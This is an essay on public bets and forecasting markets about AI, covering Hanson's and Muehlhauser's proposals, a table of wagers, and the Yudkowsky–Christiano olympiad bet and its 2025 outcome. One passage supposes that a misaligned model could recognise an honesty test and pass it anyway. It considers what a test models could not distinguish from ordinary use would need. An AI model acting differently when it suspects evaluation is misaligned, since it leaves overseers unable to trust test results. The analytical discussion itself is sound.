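Hanson took the objection that bets suit only clear-cut questions, such as horse races, more seriously than most defenders of betting. He first pointed out that every way of rewarding researchers needs some arbiter of quality, so subjects that are hard to bet on are also hard for peer review. Graduate students, for example, usually can't earn a doctorate on whether the universe is infinite, so they pick a smaller question that they hope is relevant. On this view, the streetlight effect is an old problem in research that also affects betting.

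Hanson's other answer relies on opinions converging. People who argue seriously tend to believe that enough evidence and discussion would persuade others, so they should be willing to accept the verdict of a diverse, detached group that had studied the matter. For claims on which opinions might never converge, he would let judges rule that a question is "too vague to judge". Most people could then bet on the answer, with the bet counting only if there is one. He also suggested paying judges, once enough money was at stake, to replace a hasty wording with a more careful one.

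Hanson admitted that this fails if opinions never converge and it never becomes clear that they won't. He advised people to prefer questions close to direct observation, and expected investors to favour questions that resolve sooner. Both are concessions to the critics, who complain about this pull toward easy questions.

Luke Muehlhauser applied the idea of convergence to AI in *Tricky Bets and Truth-Tracking Fields* (2014). Someone had asked him what he expected to observe because he believed one interpretation of quantum mechanics, given that its rivals predict the same experimental results. He answered that physicists tend to converge on true theories, so he expected more of them to hold his view in 20 years. He proposed the same approach for whether smarter-than-human AI is possible. Winnings from a direct bet might be worthless, because proof that such AI is possible might overturn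 the economy. But two people who trust some group of experts could bet on whether the share who think it possible will rise or fall over 20 years. If no survey existed, they could ask a random sample of the experts after 20 years how common the view was at that point and how common it had been at the start.

One commenter doubted that experts would remember past opinion accurately. Another said that physicists' views about the edges of black holes had swung sharply within five years and might swing back. Someone suggested in reply that sampling at 15, 20 and 25 years would smooth out such swings. The payout is also useful only if expert opinion moves well before the AI arrives. Muehlhauser ruled out fields such as philosophy, where opinion sometimes looks to him like a random walk.

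A looser approach is to accept ambiguous terms and agree on how to handle them. In *Use of “I’d bet” on the EA Forum is mostly metaphorical*, Sempere searched 5,000 comments on a discussion site for effective altruists, found 29 containing the word "bet", and judged that most were figures of speech. For people who do want to bet, Sempere suggests terms such as one named person's best guess, or three out of five indicators. A commenter who would "bet that Napoleon would agree with me" could offer $500 against $10 on what a historian at the London School of Economics would say. That makes the bet easier to judge, but its outcome now depends on the historian's opinion instead of Napoleon's.

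### Telling a sharper claim from a different one

Critics can accept all four benefits and still object that people often sharpen a claim by replacing it with a different one. The new claim is clear because it leaves out whatever was hard to state, which may be what the dispute was about. Sharpening helps only if the new claim keeps the part in dispute.

One way to check whether fixed terms have sharpened a claim is to ask each side, before the outcome is known, whether they would change their view of the original claim if the sharper one resolved against them. The terms have sharpened the claim if both would, and have replaced it for anyone who would not. Muehlhauser's bet meets this test for two people who trust the experts, but not for anyone who thinks that experts follow fashion.

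In the honesty test example, the original claim is that a future model will be aligned, and the sharp version is that it will pass the test. On the odds the optimist and pessimist gave, a failure would cut the optimist's confidence in the original claim from 80% to 40%, while a pass would leave the pessimist's at 20%. The test can count against only the optimist's view, so the sharp version has dropped the pessimist's main point, that a misaligned model would recognise the test.

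The check also helps the pessimist say what a better test would need. Suppose someone designs a test that models can rarely distinguish from ordinary use, and both sides agree that an aligned model would pass it 90% of the time and a misaligned one 30%. A failure would now lower the optimist's probability that the model is aligned from 80% to about 36%, and a pass would raise the pessimist's from 20% to about 43%. The optimist would expect a pass with 78% probability and the pessimist with 42%, so they could bet on it at 60%.

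All of this depends on the pessimist believing such a test is possible. A pessimist who thinks a capable enough model would see through any test will refuse the 30% figure. The two would then have no bet, but they could argue directly about whether people can build a test that a misaligned model wouldn't recognise.

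## What public bets and markets on AI have been about

People have bet on AI in public since at least 2002, so anyone can check whether the bets have mostly been about benchmark scores, product releases and revenue. The table covers eleven of the best-documented bets and offers to bet. It classifies each by what its terms measure, which may differ from what the bettors were arguing about. It leaves out many small wagers from comment threads.

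| Bet or offer | What decides it | View it stood for | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor–Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer passes a specified Turing test by the end of 2029; $20,000 | Kurzweil: machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 | Runs to the end of 2029 | Capability |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, April 2022 | At least two of seven milestones happen by 2026 (even odds) or by 2030 (3:1) | Barnett and Besiroglu: fears of dangerous AI within 3–7 years are overstated | Two takers; Barnett conceded in March 2023, Besiroglu in December 2023 | Capability |
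| Marcus's offer to Musk, 2022 | AI can do three of five tasks in 2029; $100,000, then $500,000 | Marcus: AGI will not arrive by 2029 | No reply a week later | Capability |
| Caplan–Barnett, January 2023 | AI earns A's on five of six economics midterms by January 2029; $500 each | Caplan: AI is overhyped | Caplan had not conceded in March 2023, but expected to lose | Capability |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | Colbourn received €10,000 for a charity and owes €20,000 if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027 | Colbourn: AGI is near and probably fatal | Runs to the end of 2027 | Harm |
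| Marcus–Brundage, December 2024 | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027; $2,000 against $20,000 | Brundage: progress will be very rapid | Runs to the end of 2027 | Capability |
| Caplan–Karnofsky | World output reaches four times, or falls to half, its 2024 level by 2044; $1,000 against $5,000 | Karnofsky: AI will change the economy dramatically, for good or ill | Runs to the end of 2044 | Economic effect |
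| Remmelt–Marcus (apparently not Gary Marcus), 2025 | Two of three AI revenue figures fall below set floors by the end of 2026; $5,000 against $25,000 | Remmelt: the AI market may crash | Runs to the end of 2026 | Economic effect |
| Grilo–Manheim, September 2025 | US unemployment stays below 8% in 2027; $2,000 | Grilo: no mass unemployment by then | Runs through 2027 | Economic effect |
| deBoer's offer, February 2026 | US economic indicators all stay within wide bounds until February 2029 | deBoer: AI will not remake the economy | No agreement in February 2026 | Economic effect |
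| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen–Moll and Ho, August 2026 | US real GDP per person rises 15% within a year by the end of 2033; $60,000 against $240,000 | MacAskill's side: AI may soon cause explosive growth | Runs to the end of 2033 | Economic effect |

Five of the eleven bets and markets concern capability, five concern economic effects and one concerns harm. None concerns alignment, as the critics would predict. The critics' account fits the deadlines less well, since nine of the eleven run for three years or longer. The four bets from 2025 and 2026 are all about the economy, and the one on explosive growth comes close to the dispute over takeoff. A hand-picked list of eleven can't show how common each topic is, but it shows that people can bet on AI without betting on test scores.

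### Bets on what AI can do

The oldest bet in the table began as a broad claim that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by then, meaning judges chatting by text could not reliably tell it from a person. Alan Turing left many details of the test open, so Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled them in. Three judges each interview the computer and three human foils for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must match or beat that of at least two foils. The rules also define a human as a biological person whose intelligence has not been enhanced beyond the level of 2001.

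The detail in the bet's rules proved useful in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a different version of the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. In September 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass under the bet's rules by the deadline.

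The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet in 2022, after Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus called "AGI" too vague to bet on and proposed five tasks instead, ranging from following the plot of a film to working as a cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Musk would win if AI managed three. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a larger bet in *Fortune*, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, and argued that he had misled the public about how far AI still had to go. Two years later, Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three tasks.

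Marcus also challenged Musk's later prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. After another entrepreneur offered to raise the stake, Marcus asked Musk, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, whether he would take the bet. *2025 in AI predictions* rated the prediction mostly false, but found it difficult to grade because AI's abilities are so uneven, a difficulty that written terms would have reduced.

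Marcus did agree on terms with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they dropped every task that required physical action. They didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. They still agreed that success on eight of the ten remaining tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Their judges may also count a task as done if AI could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has tried, so the result doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks the task is worth attempting.

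Thresholds and deadlines matter a great deal in bets like these. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On a related question, they gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements Marcus had proposed would happen before 2030, which is roughly the bar he had set for Musk. They expected Marcus to win one bet and lose the other, so neither result alone would be much evidence of whether his scepticism was justified.

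### A marker that both camps accept

Matthew Barnett, who researches AI trends, and Tamay Besiroglu offered their bet in reply to a post that gave more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. The bet's seven milestones were scores on three benchmarks, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a training run on about $1 billion of hardware, a robot that could empty a dishwasher, and a self-driving Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

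In the comments on *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett explained why the bet relied on benchmarks. He expected people who believe in a fast takeoff to think that AI would do well on benchmarks before AGI arrived, even if it had almost no economic effect until then. A bet on the economy would have excluded them, while benchmarks were "fairly neutral markers between takeoff views". This is the best documented example of the effect that critics describe. Because Barnett chose a measure on which both sides agreed, the bet could bear on how soon AGI would come but could not show who was right about takeoff.

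A commenter also objected to the odds. The original post gave its scenario about a 30% chance, but someone taking the bet would need to think two milestones were more than 50% likely to be met by 2026, or more than 75% likely by 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should give them a much higher probability. By then, the two sides disagreed about how the milestones related to the original claim, as well as about the claim itself.

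### What the losers changed their minds about

Barnett conceded almost three years before the earlier deadline because he thought he was very likely to lose. He had already reviewed the milestones and was shocked at how poorly he had chosen them. He estimated that about 80% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, were routine. The previous best score of 6.9% had looked impressively low, but it came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model. He first concluded that the dataset was easy, and he moved his median date for AGI by only a few years. He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot.

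Barnett's wider view changed much more, but mostly because of evidence other than the bet. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) gave a median of about 2047 for AI that transforms the economy, with 2035 as the most likely date. He later said that his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had previously been around 2070. The reasons he listed include the multi-step reasoning he had seen in ChatGPT, a forecasting model he had built, and a shorter expected delay from regulation. The bet's milestones are not on the list, though he said it was incomplete. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he argues the short-timelines side and gives a median of 10 to 15 years until US growth exceeds 5%.

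In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, Bryan Caplan argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. Barnett bet him that an AI would earn A's on five of his six latest midterms by 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan admitted in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "base rates have clearly failed me", but he didn't concede the bet because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He wrote "This is the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* after GPT-4 got the top score on a newly written exam, which he had given it to rule out the possibility that it had seen the first one before.

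Caplan did not conclude that AI would transform the economy. When he later bet against Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he wrote in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he was still sceptical that AI would do anything dramatic soon. He expected it to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. This is consistent with his changed view of the software, because exam marks are weak evidence about economic growth. A reader of the original bet had asked whether exam performance meant anything at all. Still, the original bet led Caplan, who had publicly called AI overrated, to publicly correct his view of the software within months.

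### Bets on growth and survival

The economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on explosive growth on 14 August 2026, and the parties settled the main terms on X the next day. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets them out. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, counting only peaks at least a year old. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound after a recession doesn't count. If official statistics ever count AI systems as part of the population, the bettors will still divide GDP by the number of humans. MacAskill's side breaks even at a 20% chance of winning.

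These terms are close to what the takeoff camps disagree about, since one camp expects growth on that scale and the other thinks it very unlikely. But they don't cover a takeoff that starts after 2033, or one in which AI becomes dangerous before it affects output.

Caplan and Karnofsky's bet is broader. Karnofsky wins if output reaches four times its 2024 level in 20 years, which would take growth of about 7% a year. He also wins if output halves, because he was undecided about whether the changes would be good or bad. Caplan is the judge, and he may depart from official statistics. For example, he would count goods that misaligned AI systems made for their own purposes, even if no human bought or used them. The bettors could include such a strange case because Karnofsky trusts Caplan to judge it. But the bet is about the size of the change, so whether AI turns out well doesn't affect who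 wins.

The essayist Freddie deBoer has proposed a three-year bet against AI upending the economy, but has been unable to agree on a deadline. Under the terms quoted in *zeshen's Shortform*, he wins only if several conditions all hold on 14 February 2029. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave him about a 60% chance of winning, and warned that he could lose if one small occupation shed half its jobs. The blogger Scott Alexander preferred a ten-year bet, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). Someone could expect AI to transform the economy by 2036 and still expect deBoer to win in 2029, so a three-year bet might miss the disagreement entirely.

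Even a narrower economic claim can be hard to define precisely. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus found that many possible criteria could be met without a crash. They settled on revenue floors for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Only Greg Colbourn's bet is directly about catastrophe. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) quotes Colbourn as expecting AGI within five years and a roughly 90% chance of doom if it arrives. Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. In the comments, Colbourn said that he would have preferred five years but accepted a different date to get the bet agreed, and that his main motive was to signal his concern. Other readers argued that he could have raised the money more cheaply with a loan, so the terms he accepted are a poor guide to his probabilities. If Colbourn is alive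 to repay Grilo, the reason could be that alignment was easy, that AGI was late, or that the campaign for a pause that Grilo's money supported had worked.

### Three years of asking researchers to bet

The best test of whether AI researchers want to bet comes from the AI Bookie, a column in *AI Magazine* that began asking them for scientific bets in 2018. After three years, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker reported in *Betting on bets* that they had found "universal approval of the idea" but "nearly universal silence" when they asked for actual bets. They had published three full bets, on whether voice interfaces would become standard, on autonomous weapons, and on whether machine learning would outgrow human labelling of data. They had also published ten predictions by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, and nobody had challenged any of them.

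The column's editors say they got all three bets through "direct, in-person arm twisting". One of these editors was a bettor in the first. The magazine's editor recruited people for the second at a symposium. For the third, the column's editors took over an hour of a workshop, split the participants into groups and had them draft arguments for each side. One group kept going for nearly a year.

Welty and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers are reluctant to bet publicly. A bettor has about a 50% chance of being publicly wrong, which is unusual in a field that mostly publishes positive results. Bets take time and earn less credit than ordinary papers. Researchers also learn to test hypotheses, but not to find questions on which they disagree with others.

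The column gives some support to the defenders' claim that much of the benefit of betting comes from drafting the terms. Each bet took several months to write, and the editors say that this often changed the disagreement and eventually the bettors' positions. But this evidence covers only three bets and comes from the organisers, who did not measure the changes.

The column also weakens the case that betting distorts the debate. If researchers who approve of bets almost never make them, the bets themselves cannot have taken up much of the field's attention. Any distortion would have to come from the expectation of being asked to bet, for example if people avoid claims that someone might challenge them to bet on. The low rate of betting also makes the scarcity of alignment bets in the table less informative, because people rarely bet on anything else in AI either. Barnett and Besiroglu found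 only two takers on LessWrong, a site with a culture of betting, although many of its readers expected AGI soon.

### Two market questions

On a market or a forecasting site, one person can write a question and let everyone else answer it, so two opponents don't have to agree on terms. The results can still be hard to interpret. Metaculus has long asked when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to pass four tests:

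- hold its own in a Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play

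The median date moved later while AI's measured capability rose. Forecasters give a single date for passing all four tests, so the forecast doesn't directly show which test is delaying it. The exam questions are unlikely to be the cause, because they resemble the benchmarks on which models have improved most. The Turing test and the game are more likely causes, because someone has to organise a contest and put one system through all four tests. Forecasts on a separate Metaculus question also point to the Turing test. In September 2025, their median date for an AI to pass a long, adversarial version was April 2029, though that version is harder than the one among the four tests.

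If this reading is right, the date depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests. The Marcus–Brundage rule on untried tasks avoids that problem. The median can also move later simply because time passes without an announcement, so a later date does not mean that forecasters have become less impressed by AI.

Real-money markets on which company has the best AI model resolve by a much clearer standard, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The question resolves soon, anyone can see the result, and nobody has to judge what "best" means, because in practice it means whichever model voters rank highest on the chosen day. A good trader needs to know when companies will release models and what style of answer voters like. Someone could trade well for years without learning anything about alignment or takeoff, since either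 side of those disputes could be right whichever company leads.

### Whether betting caused the pattern

Nobody has observed the same AI debate with and without the betting norm, so it's impossible to tell from the record whether the norm pushed people toward questions about capability. They may just find those questions more interesting. The AI Bookie's editors proposed five bets "of broad interest to the research community", and all five were about whether AI would solve some problem, such as detecting fake news or matching people at reading emotions, or be worth its cost. But the editors also wanted bets that a judge could settle, so their choices could reflect interest, ease of resolution or both. Bettors have also given different reasons for their choices. Barnett chose benchmarks because both sides of the takeoff debate could accept them, while Marcus and Brundage left out robotics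 partly because Brundage knew less about it.

The comments on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer contain evidence for both sides. Some readers complained that the post gave no reasons for expecting slower progress. Barnett answered that people would make fewer bets if they had to attach an argument to each one. Yet the dishwashing milestone led readers to a key point of disagreement. Barnett could not see how AGI could be imminent while robots still failed at dishes, and another reader replied that an AI might take over every country without being able to wash a dish. The writer of the original post then explained that an AI could be extremely good at writing software while understanding the physical world not much better than today's AIs do. The milestone prompted this exchange, though readers might have reached the same point without the bet.

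## What one bet on olympiad mathematics showed about takeoff

Barnett and Besiroglu wrote their own milestones and then looked for takers, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano searched for a bet together, in a long written exchange in November 2021 that Ajeya Cotra and a few others joined. Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about takeoff, and they settled on one bet, on whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students.

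### Why they couldn't bet on takeoff directly

Christiano opened by offering to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose. He was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept saying reality surprises people who think like Christiano. He thought that if this were true, Yudkowsky should be able to name something about the next few years that Christiano would get wrong. Christiano also wanted forecasts on the record, so that five years later they wouldn't both look back and see evidence for their own side.

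Yudkowsky answered that he expected business as usual until the world suddenly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth up to the end. Both would forecast the next few years by extending current trends.

They also wanted to predict different things. Christiano suggested questions about money, such as how fast the value of machine translation would grow. He guessed that it was worth about $100 million a year and that its yearly growth would be closer to twofold than tenfold. Yudkowsky had little interest in revenue or investment and had not tried to get good at predicting them. He wanted to know when systems would suddenly gain new abilities. The commenter Gwern gave the example of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Its score at predicting text followed a smooth trend, but Gwern doubted that anyone had used the trend to predict what the model would be able to do.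 Yudkowsky agreed and added that such abilities make poor bets because it is hard to pick the right milestone in advance.

Critics of the betting norm make the same complaint, but it came here from someone who was looking for a bet. Christiano didn't accept it. He was willing to use any other measure Yudkowsky proposed, and was sceptical of a view whose holder couldn't propose one.

Cotra suggested betting on how many measures in a basket of performance measures would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on terms. He expected benchmark trends to continue because developers work to improve the scores, even if the scores stopped reflecting what people care about. He also expected that both of them would look up the same past data and each claim the trend as their own prediction. He thought it was too early to bet because they hadn't yet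 located their disagreement, and he proposed working backward from their different pictures of the final period before AGI. Max H similarly proposes exploring what generates a disagreement as an alternative to betting.

### Events that favoured one side

Working backward, Yudkowsky found some events that he thought were more likely in Christiano's world than in his own. He listed three in the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022): fairly good programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Any of these could count for Christiano if it happened, but Yudkowsky had no way to win early on them, because Christiano didn't claim that any would happen soon.

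Christiano also rejected two of the three. He didn't expect there ever to be many programmers earning that much, and he expected the alignment problem to reach a critical point before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model. His answers were useful because they showed that Yudkowsky had misread what Christiano's view implied.

Christiano was willing to bet on economic growth. He gave a 25% chance that, before 2045, the world would have four consecutive years of real growth above 10% that both men agreed was caused by automation. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, so the bet would have to pay him once the end looked too close for four years of such growth to happen first. Christiano called that arrangement "kind of unsatisfying".

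Yudkowsky then looked for an event that would favour his own picture, and suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. He thought impressive feats had no particular connection to economic growth, so a machine could prove the hypothesis while the economy looked much as it does today. Christiano expected economic change to come first. He gave a one-in-three chance that a machine proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. Yudkowsky had a reservation about his suggestion, because the hypothesis might be proved by methods far from AGI.

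### How they arrived at 8% and 16%

The olympiad came up because Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic than Christiano about AI proving theorems. The IMO Grand Challenge was already a public target for building an AI that could win gold. Christiano first said this was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised to see it happen in 2024, while Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%.

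Another participant pointed out that Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and put his own probability at 16% or more. Christiano gave about 2% for 2024 and less than 4% for the end of 2025. He then checked old olympiad papers and medal thresholds and found that completely solving four of the six problems had won gold more often than he remembered, so he raised his probability of gold to 8%. He kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem.

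Christiano's February 2022 post records both predictions. In a footnote, he says they also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". They settled on the olympiad question because it would resolve within four years and someone else had already drafted most of the terms.

Yudkowsky and Christiano changed one term of the Grand Challenge for their bet. The original required developers to publish the AI's code before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the answer no even if the technical ability existed, and Christiano agreed to drop it.

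### What each outcome was worth

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of 16%, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, then by Bayes' rule an observer who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano described this as 1 bit of credit, the amount of evidence that doubles the odds. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, which is about 0.13 bits.

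The bet was lopsided because both men expected no gold. Yudkowsky gave no gold an 84% chance, so losing would have left him little to explain. Christiano said this made him uneasy and he would have preferred a question on which Yudkowsky held the more unusual view. During the 2021 exchange, Christiano had calculated that even winning all eight of a set of separate bets, with him at 4% and Yudkowsky at 12% on each, would only double his credit.

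One commenter thought even this was too generous, because the bet compared a few hours of one man's thinking with less of the other's, on a subject neither had studied closely. The commenter would give Yudkowsky only about 1.05 times the weight after a gold medal. Christiano agreed that his figures were unreasonable as advice to observers and moved them to a footnote.

The same arithmetic shows how much the pair gave up by betting on a question that would resolve early. The table compares the olympiad question with the one about the Riemann hypothesis.

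| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit if yes | Credit if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |
| A machine proves the Riemann hypothesis before sustained 7% world growth | 33% | 90% (Christiano's guess) | 2.7 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 6.7 to 1 for Christiano |

By his own probabilities, each man could expect to gain 0.04 to 0.05 bits from the olympiad question. They could have expected 1.0 to 1.3 bits from the Riemann question, more than 20 times as much. These figures are rough because Christiano gave both probabilities for the Riemann question quickly in conversation. The Riemann question was also much closer to the takeoff dispute, since it asked whether spectacular AI abilities would come before or after economic change, but it might take decades to resolve.

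### What Christiano said the bet would not show

Before the outcome was known, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would also raise his probability of a hard (fast and abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on gradual scaling.

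These numbers also imply what his probability of a hard takeoff should be if there is no gold medal. His probability today has to equal the average of his probabilities after each outcome, weighted by how likely he thinks that outcome is. If *x* is his probability of a hard takeoff after no gold, then 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × *x* = 30%, so *x* is about 28%. Four years without a gold medal should therefore have lowered his estimate for a hard takeoff by only about two points, and his estimate for transformative AI by 2040 by about one.

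Christiano also listed several things on which the result would have little bearing, and gave a reason for each:

- *Deep facts about intelligence.* He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.
- *Extrapolating trends.* Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.
- *Whether progress is continuous in crowded fields.* Few people had invested in theorem proving.
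- *Heavy investment in economically important areas before takeoff.* Theorem proving has little economic impact.

The last three are much of the reason Christiano expects a smooth takeoff. He thought many other questions would bear on them, but the two men hadn't managed to find one they disagreed on. He described the olympiad bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

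This list is hard to reconcile with a 20-point change in his probability of a hard takeoff. One possible explanation, which the post doesn't spell out, is that a gold medal would be an example of rapid progress in a neglected field, and AGI might come from a neglected approach too. The post says that a silver or bronze medal would earn Yudkowsky no credit, and that gold in only some of the four years, without a solution to the hardest problem, would change Christiano's mind less.

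### The result in July 2025

Google's AlphaProof system solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Traders were following the bet on Manifold, a site where users write questions and bet on them, mostly with play money. Before the 2025 contest, someone who was evidently Christiano posted a long comment there on how he would judge the outcome. The AI had to submit one proof per problem and finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours. Partial solutions would not count, and developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

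Christiano also addressed an ambiguity that traders had argued about for months. His wording required an AI built before the olympiad, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano preferred his own version but wouldn't have thought it crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory if an AI succeeded on that year's problems in late 2025. He said he would have given that version a 10% chance.

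Days before the contest, the market stood at 45%. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to the announcement, quoted in the LessWrong thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the model worked under contest conditions without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. Two days later, Google announced that a version of its Gemini model had also reached the gold standard, with the olympiad's own coordinators doing the grading. Google's model had solved the same five problems and received the same score (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

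Both announcements came within a week of the contest, the period in which Christiano had said he would give developers the benefit of the doubt. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest under his rule. The 2025 contest therefore counted against his 8% forecast that an AI would win gold, but was consistent with his 4% forecast that one would solve the hardest problem.

He had also thought that a gold would most likely come from a traditional theorem prover getting lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Instead, two language models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and reached a threshold of 35. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose training methods, not ones specific to the olympiad. Outsiders had no way to check this claim, but it surprised people more than the medal did.

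### One question, several verdicts

A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that the linked market "has now resolved to yes, with Paul confirming". But some copies of the market's page show "N/A", meaning that Manifold gave no result, with the date 9 December. In the comments on a Manifold copy with this label, traders are still looking ahead to the July 2025 olympiad, so the label must date from December 2024, seven months before the contest.

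The "N/A" verdict almost certainly applies to the sweepstakes version of the market, which had cash prizes, and the "yes" to the play-money version. Manifold had added the sweepstakes to the existing play-money market. When a user asked why the sweepstakes had closed, someone replied on the Manifold page that the criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstakes and that the market had been "sweepified in haste". Traders kept using the play-money version, with comments about models released in early 2025, and it was still open days before the contest.

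The result depended heavily on the wording. A third market, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), counted only AIs that at least some outsiders could use. It resolved "no" on 29 July because the winning models were still experimental. Yudkowsky would also have lost under the original Grand Challenge rules, which required the model to be published, a condition he had rejected in 2021. Neither company had published its model.

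### How much the medal revealed

Before the contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to separate hype from information in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025). Its follow-up, *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), argued that the problems had been unusually bad at revealing anything new. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 50 is "brutal". Five of the six problems were rated 25 or lower, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, which had happened only twice.

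AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, solved the 2025 problem rated 25 when given several tries. Problem 6 was so hard that the new models' failure to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. An exam with more problems between those five and Problem 6 in difficulty would have shown much more about what the models could do.

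Epoch AI saw progress in reliability. With one submission, each model wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in a format that software can't check automatically. The methods were sometimes clumsy. On the easiest problem, the models needed paragraphs of algebra where a person could explain in one sentence that removing a line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle.

Epoch AI's argument weakens the medal as evidence about AI, but it doesn't show that the bet was badly settled. Christiano had said in 2022 that gold depended heavily on which problems came up, and that four attempts gave an AI a good chance of a lucky year. His 8% forecast already included that luck. An observer can credit Yudkowsky with a better forecast and still think the models' mathematical ability changed only a little that month.

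Commenters also disagreed about whether the result was predictable. One wrote in the comments on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that the headline result was "obviously going to happen". Another replied that the market had been at about 40% beforehand, so many people who were paying attention had not thought it obvious.

### What it did for the argument about takeoff

Christiano's 8% was probably too low, although one event can't establish that, since events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. Before the contest, he had written that public progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task in a field he knew as a contestant, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the subject on which they differed most. Anyone who offers to bet on any topic has this problem, because the opponent will look for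 the weakest of many forecasts. A loss is therefore weaker evidence about the other forecasts than a loss on a randomly chosen topic would be.

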